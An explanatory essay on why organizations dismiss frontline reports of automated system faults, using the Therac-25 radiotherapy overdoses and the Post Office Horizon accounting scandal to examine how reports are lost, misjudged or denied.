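# Why organizations disbelieve frontline reports of automated system errors

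## What is a frontline report, and what happens to it?

A frontline report is a statement that an automated system has gone wrong, made by someone who uses it, operates it or is subject to its decisions. It may come from a patient who says a radiation machine burned her, a technician who complains that the machine keeps stopping with an unexplained error code, a branch manager who reports that her computerized accounts show a shortfall she cannot find in the till, or a benefit recipient who writes back that the debt in a letter is wrong. Caseworkers and support staff also make reports, often on someone else's behalf, because they see the same odd result in one file after another. Users of AI chatbots are the newest group and already a very large one.

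A report is right if it points to a system fault, meaning an error in the software, its data, its rules or its configuration, rather than a mistake or fraud by the person reporting. The definition includes rules because a program can follow its instructions exactly and still bill people for money they do not owe.

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, use the term "affected population" for the people in a position to report on a given system. They define it broadly, so for ChatGPT it could include users' loved ones. Relatives do report. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), which draws on 185 reports, had a separate questionnaire for second-hand accounts, where respondents identified themselves as a parent, sibling, romantic partner or other.

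What happens to a report also depends on who receives it. It can go to the system's owner, to a customer of the owner, such as a hospital that has bought an AI note-taking product, or to an outsider, such as a regulator or a charity. As Dai and colleagues point out, the owner has the fullest information and can change the system directly, but can also choose to ignore what the reports show collectively. An outsider has little information beyond the reports and must rely on pressure through the press or the courts.

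### Four cases

Four well-documented episodes show how long an owner can take to concede that the people complaining were right.

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that a hospital physicist asked AECL in June 1985 whether an overdose was possible, and that the company recognized a software problem in April 1986, after the fifth overdose.

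Horizon, the accounting system that the British Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999, sometimes showed losses that had never happened. The Post Office used these figures to prosecute branch managers or make them pay. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that complaints began almost as soon as Horizon was installed, yet the Post Office rejected them until the managers won in the High Court in 2019.

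The Australian government's Robodebt scheme estimated welfare debts by averaging people's income over time. It raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The scheme began in July 2015 and was being heavily criticized in public by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts based on averaged income alone until November 2019, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

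The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to select childcare benefit claims for checks, and demanded ruinous repayments from tens of thousands of parents, often over small paperwork errors. The national ombudsman sided with a group of these parents in 2017. The government apologized in 2019 and resigned over the affair in January 2021.

### The stages of a report

In each of these cases, the report went through several stages before anyone with power over the system had to form an opinion on it. To illustrate the stages with an invented present-day example, suppose a woman asks a chatbot how long to wait between two doses of a painkiller. The chatbot answers two hours, but the leaflet in the box gives six.

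She has to notice the error, which depends on whether she reads the leaflet, and people vary in how much they check. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and about three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said that they check its output at least some of the time. These figures are self-reported, and someone who checks some of the time can still miss an answer that matters. People can also notice an injury without recognizing that a fault caused it. The first Therac-25 patient felt the burn at once, but her oncologist initially attributed the reddening to her disease or to a normal reaction to treatment.

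Next she has to complain. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1981), an article in the sociology of law, divides this step into "naming, blaming, claiming": a person perceives an injury, holds somebody responsible for it, and takes the grievance to them. Any of these stages may not happen. The woman with the painkiller may blame herself for phrasing her question badly and go no further. According to the article, only a tiny fraction of the events that could become formal disputes do, and these early stages determine how many cases reach an institution and what they contain.

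If she does blame the chatbot, she needs a way to report it. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 8 had no feedback mechanism. They also watched 13 eBay users, a small sample from one company, try a prototype feedback tool. In a scenario they considered serious, some users skipped the thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons, which they thought were for voting, and looked for a "report" option or customer support instead. Some doubted that anyone on the product team would read what they wrote.

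The organization then records the report. Its intake consists of the channels through which reports arrive and the way it records them, and much can be lost at this stage without anyone deciding to reject anything. A thumbs-down alone records only that someone disapproved. Many of the forms that Frik and colleagues examined also offered preset categories. These always covered the quality of the output (relevance, accuracy, tone) but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content. On a form with no category for harm, dangerous advice about a medicine is recorded as "inaccurate", just as a wrong release date for a film would be.

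Someone then triages the reports, which means sorting them by likely cause, severity and urgency, and deciding which to investigate. The guess about cause matters most, because a report that the sorter attributes to the user usually goes no further. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. One of the few who had tried to report a harmful experience recalled a moderator suggesting that the user had probably tried to jailbreak the model, or trick it into breaking its safety rules. The interviews give only the users' side, so they cannot show whether the moderator was right.

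Investigating a reported fault usually depends on reproducing it, which means making it happen again under observation. This can be hard with a chatbot because its output can differ from one attempt to the next, so an engineer who types in the painkiller question may get the correct answer. Faults in older software can be just as hard to reproduce. An AECL engineer failed to reproduce the Therac-25 error until the hospital's physicist explained that the operator had to edit the prescription quickly.

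Suppose the engineer does see the wrong dose. If she doesn't have the power to withdraw the model or put a warning on it, she needs to escalate the report, which means passing it to someone with the authority to investigate, halt or change the system. That person decides whether to fix the fault, warn users, switch something off or leave things as they are.

The last step is the reply, if there is one. *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025) found that developers' answers to user reviews were largely generic templates that resolved little and often sent the reviewer to another support channel. Developers also answered reviews about generative AI less often than other reviews. A poor reply can stop people from reporting problems to the owner again. One user interviewed by Eom and colleagues said they left a companion app because its developers turned confrontational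 with people who posted about legitimate problems.

### How reports disappear

The figures below are invented. They show what happens when a real system fault has harmed 1,000 people and each stage loses some of the reports.

| Stage | Share that continues | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | – | 1,000 |
| They complain | half | 500 |
| Staff log the complaint as a possible system fault | one fifth | 100 |
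| Someone investigates | 30% | 30 |
| The report reaches an engineer | half | 15 |

A manager in charge of any one stage could defend its rate, but multiplied together, the rates let through 1.5%. Because the rates multiply, the best place to intervene is the stage with the most room for improvement. If everybody complained and nothing else changed, 30 reports would reach an engineer. If staff instead logged every complaint as a possible system fault, 75 would.

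Fifteen reports may be enough if someone notices that they describe the same fault. A rare fault is more likely to be missed. If it affects only 20 people, and each independently has the same 1.5% chance of reaching an engineer, there is a 74% chance that no engineer hears of it. The reports that get through may also differ from those that don't, because people differ in how readily they complain, how well they write and what records they keep.

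Real figures are scarce, but one from medicine suggests that the invented ones are not unreasonably pessimistic. Leveson and Turner cite a study by the US Congress's audit office, presented in 1989, which found that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of medical devices, knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions that occurred in hospitals. This was partly because of the law. During the Therac-25 accidents, federal rules required reports of such events from manufacturers and importers but not from the hospitals where they happened. Congress changed this in 1990.

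### Two ways to be wrong

An owner that receives a report can make two mistakes: a wrong dismissal, which is rejecting a report of a real fault, and a wrong acceptance, which is treating a report as showing a system fault when there is none.

An owner can avoid wrongly dismissing reports by believing all of them, or avoid wrongly accepting reports by believing none. To avoid both errors, it would need evidence that separates true reports from mistaken ones every time, and the evidence available when a report arrives rarely does. For example, a branch manager might write a letter saying that the computer shows a shortfall of £2,000 but no money is missing. An honest manager would write this if the software had shown a false loss, but so would a manager who had miscounted or taken the cash. Any rule that relies on the letter alone has to treat all three the same way.

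The owner can set a stricter test. It might accept such a claim only if a second branch shows the same discrepancy in the same week. That would reject most thieves, but also every manager whose branch was the only one affected by the fault. A looser test would reject fewer honest managers but accept more thieves. Better evidence, such as detailed logs or a successful reproduction, can reduce both errors, but gathering it takes time and money, and a real fault keeps doing harm in the meantime. Pooling reports also helps. Dai and colleagues note that one person's bad experience does not necessarily imply a problem with the system, whereas many similar experiences may. It is harder to say how far an owner may reasonably rely on the base rate, the share of all incoming reports that turn out to reflect a system fault.

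The owner bears most of the losses from wrongly accepting a report, such as wasted engineers' time, debts written off without cause, or a machine that stands idle while patients wait. But wrongly dismissing a report largely harms the person who made it and anyone else the fault goes on to affect. An owner that considers only the harm to itself will therefore make its test for accepting reports too strict.

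Investigating a report is a smaller commitment than accepting it. An owner can investigate a claim it thinks is probably mistaken, and it can stop collecting a disputed debt while it does so.

### Disbelief, non-receipt and inaction

Wrong dismissal is only one reason a report may fail to get a fault fixed. The organization may also never receive the report, or may believe it and do too little. These failures look similar from outside because the fault persists in each case, but they need different fixes. A better feedback form, for example, won't help if the system's owner already knows about the fault and prefers to leave it alone.

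Disbelief and insincere denial can also be hard to tell apart in the records. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry concluded that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or at the very least should have known that the first version of Horizon was capable of error, while the Post Office maintained that the system's data was always accurate. If these employees knew, their denials were insincere, but if they only should have known, they may have believed what they were telling the branch managers.

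All three failures occurred in the Therac-25 case. AECL's quality assurance manager told the FDA that nobody had reported the first overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, to the company before March 1986, although the hospital's physicist had asked it "some rather odd questions". The physicist said he had asked whether the machine could deliver its electron beam without spreading it, and that AECL's engineers called back three days later to say this was impossible. Whether this was non-receipt or disbelief depends on whether his question counts as a report. After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL accepted that something was wrong and modified the machine. But when the Canadian radiation regulator asked that certain malfunctions end a treatment instead of pausing it, the company only cut the number of times an operator could resume from five to three.

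One failure can also contribute to another. In February 1986 AECL wrote to a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that its machine could not have caused a patient's injury. It gave two pages of technical reasons and added that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". But AECL had sent its own engineer to Hamilton in the summer of 1985, and the Marietta patient had sued the company that autumn.

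## Why did the maker of the Therac-25 tell hospitals an overdose was impossible?

The letter to Yakima was one of three replies in which AECL told a hospital that the Therac-25 could not have done what the staff suspected. The others went to Marietta in June 1985 and to Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. Each time, the machine had overdosed a patient. AECL based its answers on calculations and test results, but neither properly accounted for the software.

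### How the machine worked

The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator, which speeds up electrons to make a beam that destroys tumors. It treated tumors near the surface with the electrons themselves and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing the electrons at a target. X-ray mode needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong, because the filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed most of them.

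A rotating turntable put the right equipment in the beam's path. In electron mode, this was a set of magnets that spread the beam to a safe concentration. In X-ray mode, it was the target and the filter. Operators used a third position, which had only a mirror and a light, to line up the patient, and the beam should never have come on there. At X-ray strength, without the target and filter in place, the beam could burn a hole through a patient.

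The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and separate protective circuits that blocked the beam if the setup was wrong. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. According to Leveson and Turner, one programmer developed the software over several years, reusing routines from the older machines.

### Six overdoses and AECL's replies

On June 3, 1985, a 61-year-old woman in Marietta felt a burst of heat during an electron treatment and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was not possible. Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, asked AECL whether the machine could have delivered an unspread beam, and AECL essentially told him it could not. About two weeks later, he noticed a red patch on her back that matched one on her front, as though a beam had passed through her. He later estimated that she had received 15,000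 to 20,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), when a normal treatment is about 200. The machine's printout feature was off that day, so the hospital had no paper record of the dose. Still also told the journalist Barbara Wade Rose that he had told colleagues about the incident, and that AECL had phoned to warn him that this was libel unless he had proof. *Fatal Dose* (Rose, 1994) gives only his account of the call because AECL declined to be interviewed.

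Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, the machine stopped five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator followed standard practice and pressed the "P" key to proceed, then kept pressing it after each stop until the machine had stopped five times and locked. An AECL technician later estimated the patient's dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads. AECL accepted that something had gone wrong this time, and its engineers suspected one of the three microswitches that signaled the turntable's position to the computer. They modified the switch system and the software that read it. In September AECL told hospitals that the new design was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. AECL had earlier written to American users asking them to check the turntable by eye, but had not mentioned that a patient had been hurt.

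In December, a woman in Yakima developed parallel red stripes on her hip after treatment on one of the modified machines. The staff ruled out chemotherapy. When they learned that she slept on a heating pad, they X-rayed it, but its wires did not match the stripes. They wrote to AECL on January 31, 1986, received the denial three weeks later and put the injury down to "cause unknown". AECL's September claim had already made them doubt their suspicions. "Based on that letter we figured it couldn't be the machine," David Judd, a physicist at the hospital, told Rose.

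On March 21, 1986, the machine in Tyler stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units prescribed. The operator pressed "P" to proceed. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so she did not know that the first dose had hurt the patient, who was getting up to find help when the second one hit him. He died that summer. Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. One of them reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient, and Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, recalled AECL staff telling him that they knew of no other overexposures. They suggested that an electric shock had hurt the patient, but an independent engineering firm found no electrical fault, and the hospital put the machine back into service on April 7.

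Four days after treatment resumed, the same operator saw the same message while treating a man for skin cancer on his face. The patient died three weeks later. Hager took the machine out of service, and he and the operator worked out how to reproduce the fault. AECL then stopped denying the fault.

After the sixth overdose, at Yakima in January 1987, nobody claimed this time that an overdose was impossible. AECL investigated immediately and told users within nine days how to avoid a repeat. The patient should have received 86 rads but may have received 8,000 to 10,000, and died in April. AECL had not yet installed the changes planned after Tyler, which one of its quality assurance managers told the FDA would have prevented this accident.

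### What AECL's confidence rested on

In March 1983 AECL analyzed the machine's safety with a fault tree, which works backward from an accident through the events that could cause it and combines their probabilities. AECL assigned the event "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, or four in a billion, without justification. It also stated that "any residual software errors are not included in the analysis". The tree's assumptions suggest that it covered only computer errors caused by faulty components or random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. At best, the number estimated how often failing hardware would make a correct program select the wrong mode. It did not measure whether the program was correct, so it was not evidence against a report that the program had gone wrong.

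The claim of a 100,000-fold improvement had the same weakness. Leveson and Turner could only guess where it came from. Their suggestion is that AECL took the chance of a microswitch failing, typically about 1 in 100,000, and multiplied it by the chance that the other interlocks would fail too. But a better switch reduces only the accidents that a bad switch causes. When two separate causes are both rare, the total risk is roughly their sum:

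P(overdose) ≈ P(switch failure causes it) + P(software error causes it)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the switch and one other cause each produced one overdose in 10,000 treatments. Making overdoses from the switch 100,000 times rarer would cut the total from 2 in 10,000 to just over 1 in 10,000, so the machine would be about twice as safe. If the switch had never caused an overdose, the change would have achieved nothing, and AECL did not know that the switch had caused one. AECL told the FDA in its report on Hamilton that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause of the accident".

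AECL nevertheless used the figure to reject the report from Yakima, according to *Medical Devices*, an appendix to Leveson's (1995) book on software safety. AECL dismissed the report on the grounds that the modification had worked, even though a radiation burn on a modified machine was some of the best evidence available that it had not.

Leveson thinks this mistake is common. In *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017), she wrote that in every software-related accident she had investigated or read about over 30 years, somebody had used a probabilistic risk assessment to convince decision makers that the accident could not happen. Engineers and managers often kept believing the assessment after the first accident. Her sample consists of accidents, so it can't show how often such assessments are right, but it does suggest that they are a poor reason to dismiss a report of an accident that has already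 happened. She prefers the rule in the US Navy's submarine safety program, which bases safety decisions only on evidence that people can verify by observation, measurement or test, and does not accept predicted probabilities.

Failed attempts to reproduce the fault also reassured people, including some who had no reason to protect AECL. In Marietta, Still stayed late to fire test beams into water and air, and the safety system shut the beam off whenever he altered the prescribed settings. A failed attempt is evidence against a report only if the test would probably have revealed a real fault. The engineers who spent a day in Tyler did not know that the fault depended on how fast the operator typed, so their failure to reproduce it was little evidence that it didn't exist.

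AECL also interpreted failed reproductions inconsistently, though each time it reached an explanation that did not implicate the software. Its engineers never reproduced the supposed switch failure in Hamilton, and the quality assurance manager later testified that tests of the switch were "inconclusive", yet the company settled on the switch as the likely cause. In Tyler, AECL took the failure to reproduce the malfunction as evidence that the machine was fine.

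The machine's messages also made overdoses harder to recognize. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and most malfunctions had nothing to do with patient safety. The Tyler hospital's documents described "Malfunction 54" only as a "dose input 2" error, which an AECL technician later testified meant a dose either too high or too low. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to the malfunctions, and that her training had led her to think it was virtually impossible to overdose a patient because there were "so many safety mechanisms". The display would have misled even a vigilant operator, because the chambers that measured the radiation became saturated by such an intense beam and indicated a low dose. A patient's account of being burned therefore contradicted the only measurement in the room.

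Finally, AECL had no procedure for connecting one report with another. FDA investigators commented that it had no mechanism for following up suspected accidents. Engineers received Still's question, at least some administrators learned of the Marietta lawsuit, and a technical support supervisor replied to Yakima. The teaching case *A History of the Introduction and Shut Down of Therac-25* (Huff, 2003) found no evidence that news of the lawsuit reached the people who replied to later reports. Twice in 1985, once at the Marietta clinic, AECL dealt with a problem involving the "cursor up" key in the machine's service mode, and both times it thought it had fixed the problem. The operator in the Tyler accidents used the same key, but nobody can now establish whether the earlier problem was related.

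### How a physicist and an operator reproduced the fault

After the second Tyler accident, the operator remembered exactly what she had typed. She and Hager stayed at the console that Friday night and repeated the sequence for hours until "Malfunction 54" appeared. Hager then practiced until he could produce it at will. After he explained to AECL how fast to type, the company produced a similar malfunction on its own machine and measured a dose of 25,000 rads.

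The cause was a race condition, a type of software error in which the result depends on the timing of tasks that run at the same time. Leveson and Turner reconstructed it from AECL's description to the FDA:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, although the patient needed electrons, and moved through the other fields to the bottom of the screen.
2. One part of the program selected the beam settings for X-rays and began adjusting a set of magnets, which took about eight seconds.
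3. Within those eight seconds, the operator noticed her mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom.
4. The program should have caught the change and started the setup again. But it looked for edits only during the first of several delays while it set the magnets, so it missed any later ones.
5. A separate part of the program, which controlled the turntable, used the new entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
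6. The screen showed the correct electron prescription and "beam ready". Nothing in the software compared the beam settings with the turntable's position, so when the operator turned on the beam, it came on at X-ray strength without the X-ray target or filter in its path.

The fault was hard to find because an engineer working carefully through a test would probably take more than eight seconds to make the correction, while an experienced operator could make it in less. The person whose report AECL had doubted was the one who knew how to trigger the fault.

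The same error had been causing trouble at the University of Chicago without anyone recognizing it. A Therac-20 there blew fuses and tripped breakers as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it. Frank Borger, a physicist at the university, heard about the accidents in Tyler and traced the failures to the students' unusual ways of editing the prescription. The error had killed people in Texas, but it only blew fuses on the Therac-20 because that machine still had protective circuits that kept the beam from turning on.

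The second Yakima accident had a different cause. During setup, the program added one to a counter each time it ran a certain test, and any value other than zero meant it still had to check the turntable. The counter could not go higher than 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at that moment, with the turntable still in the position for lining up the patient. Rose attributes the Hamilton overdose and the first Yakima one to this error too. Leveson and Turner are more cautious, and reasonably so. An FDA official thought the error had probably caused the Hamilton overdose, but there is not enough surviving evidence to identify the specific errors behind the first three accidents.

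### Users and regulators

AECL had told Yakima and Tyler that there were no similar cases, and a hospital on its own had no way to check. This changed when the hospitals' physicists formed a user group in 1986. At its first meeting, everyone complained about how little information they received, and AECL's representative answered that the company did not want to spread rumors. Some hospitals had already added their own safety devices. AECL called one of these, an interlock in Vancouver, redundant, but the users disagreed. In March 1987 the users met with AECL and the American and Canadian regulators, reviewed all six accidents, and agreed on a list of changes in a single day.

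Regulators could demand answers that a hospital could not. The FDA first heard about Tyler from the Texas health department, before AECL filed its own report on April 15, 1986. That same day AECL sent hospitals a letter telling them to remove the cap from the "cursor up" key and tape its switch open. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger, declared the machine defective on May 2 and demanded a plan to correct it. But it waited until February 1987, after the second Yakima accident, to ask AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment. *Medical Device Recalls* (1989), a report by Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO), explained that the FDA could request a recall but could not order one without going to court. AECL's final plan, in July 1987, included hardware that could shut off the beam independently of the software. It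 also included a separate sensor for the turntable's position, of the kind a consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended in September 1985.

The FDA might have stepped in sooner if it had known about the earlier cases. A GAO survey found that the FDA learned of less than 1% of device problems. The survey asked hospitals about their most significant problems with 10 types of device in 1984. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986) reports that hospitals told someone outside, usually the manufacturer or distributor, about roughly half of these problems and less than half of those that had injured a patient. They made 83% of these reports orally, so most left no formal record.

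The survey covered the period just before December 1984, when a new rule began requiring manufacturers and importers to report to the FDA whenever they learned of information that "reasonably suggests" that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Bowsher, the head of the GAO, told Congress in *Medical Devices* (1989) that reports rose from about 2,500 a year to about 18,000. Even so, only a quarter of the manufacturers the FDA expected to report did so in any given year, and some did not know about the rule.

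The rule also left the manufacturer to judge first whether its machine could have caused an injury. A company that wrongly ruled this out could decide it had nothing to report, and since the hospital did not have to report the injury either, the FDA might never hear about the case. As far as Leveson and Turner could determine, nobody reported the Marietta overdose to the FDA until after the Tyler accidents.

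### Did AECL believe its own denials?

The Yakima letter is the easiest to defend. It said there had been no "similar damage", and Rose suggests that this may have referred to the unusual striped burn. The statements AECL's staff reportedly made in Tyler are harder to excuse. The company had told regulators about the Hamilton injury months before, yet according to Hager, its quality assurance manager was among those who said that AECL knew of no overexposures. An anonymous source at the Tyler hospital told Rose that AECL's people knew the machine could hurt patients, but someone at the hospital was poorly placed to know what AECL's engineers believed. The engineers may have thought that the new switches had solved the problem, which would explain their confidence in the machine but not a statement that there had been no earlier overdose.

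The surviving evidence can't settle why AECL told hospitals an overdose was impossible. The FDA investigated the machine's defects and oversaw their correction, but no formal accident inquiry followed, and the lawsuits were settled, so no court ruled on what AECL knew. Leveson and Turner worked from depositions, letters and government files. They had no detailed information about how AECL managed its software or quality control, and had to infer most of it from correspondence. They also warn that the documents may contain errors. AECL's denial to the Yakima hospital survives in writing, but the evidence for its denials to the Marietta and Tyler hospitals is largely the recollections of staff, whose employers also faced lawsuits. Leveson had been an expert witness in two of the cases. AECL told Rose in 1994 that the article was inaccurate in places and gave the company too little credit for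 responding quickly, but declined to say which parts were wrong.

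## Why did the Post Office blame its branch managers and not its software?

Unlike AECL, which settled its lawsuits, the Post Office fought its branch managers in court for years and lost. Two High Court judgments, a Court of Appeal ruling and a statutory inquiry have described in detail how it handled their reports.

The Post Office used Horizon's figures to prosecute branch staff in England and Wales between 2000 and autumn 2013. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that in every case the Post Office asserted or implied that those figures were wholly reliable. Law Gazette reports more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, some of which public prosecutors obtained in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Many more people paid for losses that never happened. By mid-2025, about 10,000 people were eligible to claim compensation.

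### How a branch balanced its books

The Post Office runs only a small share of its branches itself. Subpostmasters run most of the others. They are self-employed and work under a contract with the Post Office, often from a counter in a village shop. The cash and stock belong to the Post Office, and the subpostmaster has to account for them.

Horizon recorded each transaction at the counter and used the records to calculate how much cash the branch ought to hold:

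expected cash = opening cash + cash received − cash paid out

At the end of each accounting period, the subpostmaster counted the cash and typed in the total. Horizon then worked out the difference:

discrepancy = counted cash − expected cash

Suppose a branch starts with £10,000, takes in £30,000 and pays out £25,000. It should hold £15,000, and if the subpostmaster counts £15,000, the books balance. But if Horizon records one £2,000 deposit twice, it will calculate that the branch should hold £17,000 and report a £2,000 shortfall, although no money is missing.

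The cash count was the only figure in this calculation that came from outside Horizon. Someone who kept paper books could add up the columns again. A subpostmaster could print reports of her branch's transactions, but she could not examine the central records or the software, so recounting the cash might only confirm that it differed from Horizon's figure.

She also had to close the accounts to keep trading. From 2005 Horizon had no button for disputing a discrepancy, so she had to telephone to dispute one. Otherwise she could put in her own money or choose to "settle centrally", which moved the amount to a central account as a debt.

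### From a keystroke to a false debt

One documented fault takes its name from Callendar Square, a branch in Falkirk, Scotland, that reported it in 2005. It lay in Riposte, a program Horizon used to store records and copy them between the counters in a branch. Mr. Justice Fraser, the High Court judge who heard the subpostmasters' case, examined it in his second judgment of 2019. With invented amounts, it could work like this:

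1. A branch keeps its cash in separate "stock units", such as one for each till. A clerk moves £3,000 from unit A to unit B and records the transfer on her counter's computer.
2. A colleague accepts the transfer at another counter, and Horizon adds £3,000 to the cash it expects in unit B.
3. The counters should now copy this record to one another. Because of the fault, one of them doesn't receive it and still shows the transfer as outstanding.
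4. Someone at that counter accepts the transfer, and Horizon adds another £3,000.
5. When the subpostmaster balances the branch, unit B holds £3,000 less than Horizon expects. She counts again, gets the same answer and has to make good the difference.

An engineer comparing the two sides of the transfer would see that £3,000 had gone out and £6,000 had come in. The clerk who pressed the key would have no reason to suspect anything, and the subpostmaster would see only a shortfall.

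Fujitsu, which developed and supported Horizon, fixed the fault in 2006, long after its engineers had learned of it. In February of that year, Anne Chambers, one of its support specialists, wrote that the problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks".

### What happened when a subpostmaster called

The Post Office ran one helpline for questions about transactions and accounts, and Fujitsu ran a second for technical problems. This split sorted reports by cause before anyone had investigated the cause. An unexplained shortfall looks like an accounting problem even when a software fault caused it, so the caller would naturally be sent to the Post Office's line, where staff could not examine the software.

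Operators worked from prepared guidance. Subpostmasters recalled being told to count again, look for a mistyped figure, wait for a correction or pay. These were sensible first steps, since people do miscount cash and mistype figures, but the steps could only find mistakes made in the branch. When they failed, somebody needed to examine Horizon's records, and many calls ended before that happened.

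Calls that did go further passed through several levels of Fujitsu support. Specialists at the third level could examine a branch's data and pass software faults to developers at the fourth. The specialists also kept the known error log, which described the symptoms of each problem, its cause if they had found it, and what to do about it. When a new call came in, an engineer could search the log for a match.

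The log gave Fujitsu's engineers a reasonable way to connect one report with another, which AECL had lacked, but subpostmasters could not search it. The Post Office later told the High Court that it did not use the log and that, as far as it knew, nothing in the log could affect the accuracy of a branch's accounts. Fraser found that the log and Fujitsu's records of individual incidents showed the opposite.

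Even a specialist's investigation could mislead. Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, says he called the helplines 91 times in 2004 as his shortfalls grew to about £25,000. A Fujitsu specialist checked the branch's data and found no sign of a system fault. As with AECL's day of tests in Tyler, that result was useful only if the check would have revealed an existing fault. The Post Office sued Castleton, and in 2007 he lost in the High Court, where he had no lawyer. He owed £321,000 in legal costs and went bankrupt.

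Many callers to the helpline also remember hearing that nobody else had the problem. Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire, says that when she followed an operator's instructions, a shortfall of about £2,000 doubled on the screen. She says the helpline told her she was the only one with the problem.

The operator may have believed this. Someone who answers calls one at a time, without access to the engineers' log, may never have heard of a similar case. But "you are the only one" is a claim about thousands of branches, which one operator's experience couldn't support. The claim was badly wrong, because complaints of false figures had been coming in almost from the start.

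It also harmed subpostmasters, because one who believed it had good reason to suspect herself, her staff or her family, and little reason to look for others in the same position. Subpostmasters did not form a national campaign group, the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance, until 2009. By 2016 the group was preparing a court case that about 555 people would join, and their pooled complaints carried more weight than any single caller's had.

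### Creditor, investigator and prosecutor

Under the standard contract, subpostmasters had to make good any losses caused by their own "negligence, carelessness or error" or by their assistants. In his first judgment, in March 2019, Fraser held that this wording made them liable for a shortfall shown by the software only if the Post Office could show that the loss was real and that the subpostmaster was responsible for it. In practice, the Post Office had treated shortfalls as real losses and left subpostmasters to prove otherwise.

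A subpostmaster was poorly placed to contest a shortfall. The Post Office held the records or could ask Fujitsu for them, and it could suspend her, end her contract or deduct the money from her pay. Some subpostmasters could not pay, and declared cash they did not have so that they could close the accounts and open the next morning. The declaration was false whatever had caused the shortfall, so an error in Horizon could lead an honest person to give investigators evidence of dishonesty.

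The Post Office then investigated the suspected crime itself. In England and Wales, anybody may bring a private prosecution, and the Post Office brought many. Its own lawyers decided whether to charge people, so no independent prosecutor had to look at the evidence first.

Hamilton's case shows how little the investigation could matter. The Post Office's investigator reported that he had found no evidence of theft, but the Post Office charged her with stealing about £36,000. It dropped the theft charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting and agreed to repay the money. During the negotiations, a lawyer for the Post Office wrote that it would not accept a plea that blamed the computer.

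An organization in this position has a conflict of interest whenever someone it accuses reports a system fault. If the report is right, the organization loses the debt and the prosecution. It may also have to reopen every earlier case that relied on the same software, so each conviction gives it more reason not to admit a fault. In August 2010, Rod Ismay, a Post Office manager, wrote an internal paper defending Horizon. He warned that if the Post Office commissioned a review and seemed to doubt its own system, it would have to stop all its prosecutions, and the Court of Appeal might face questions about people already in prison. He presented these as risks of holding a review, although they were excellent reasons to hold one. Ismay later told the Inquiry that he had been asked to set out the reasons for confidence in Horizon.

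If someone else had decided whether to prosecute, that would have removed part of the Post Office's conflict of interest, but perhaps not enough. Public prosecutors made that decision in Scotland and Northern Ireland, and courts there still convicted people using Horizon's figures. According to the Inquiry, some of these prosecutions came after 2013, when the Post Office stopped bringing its own. An independent prosecutor who gets all the technical evidence from the accuser can easily repeat the accuser's mistake.

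### The presumption that computers work

Because criminal defendants do not normally have to prove their innocence, one might expect a prosecution that depended on Horizon to have to show that Horizon worked. Until 2000, English law required something like this. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a computer-produced document was admissible as evidence of a fact only if the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. That party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or had malfunctioned only in ways that did not affect the document.

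In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing this section without a replacement. It reasoned that most computer errors were either easy to detect or caused by mistakes in the data people entered. Parliament repealed the section in 1999. Since the change took effect in 2000, while the Post Office was installing Horizon in its branches, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the Law Commission's conclusions were wrong, and the Callendar Square fault supports this, because the clerk had entered nothing false and Horizon gave her no sign of an error.

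A defendant can rebut the presumption. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), if she shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the other side has to prove that it was. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that she is unlikely to have evidence of a fault without access to the system. To justify a request for the error records, she has to say what might be wrong, but those records are the best source of that information.

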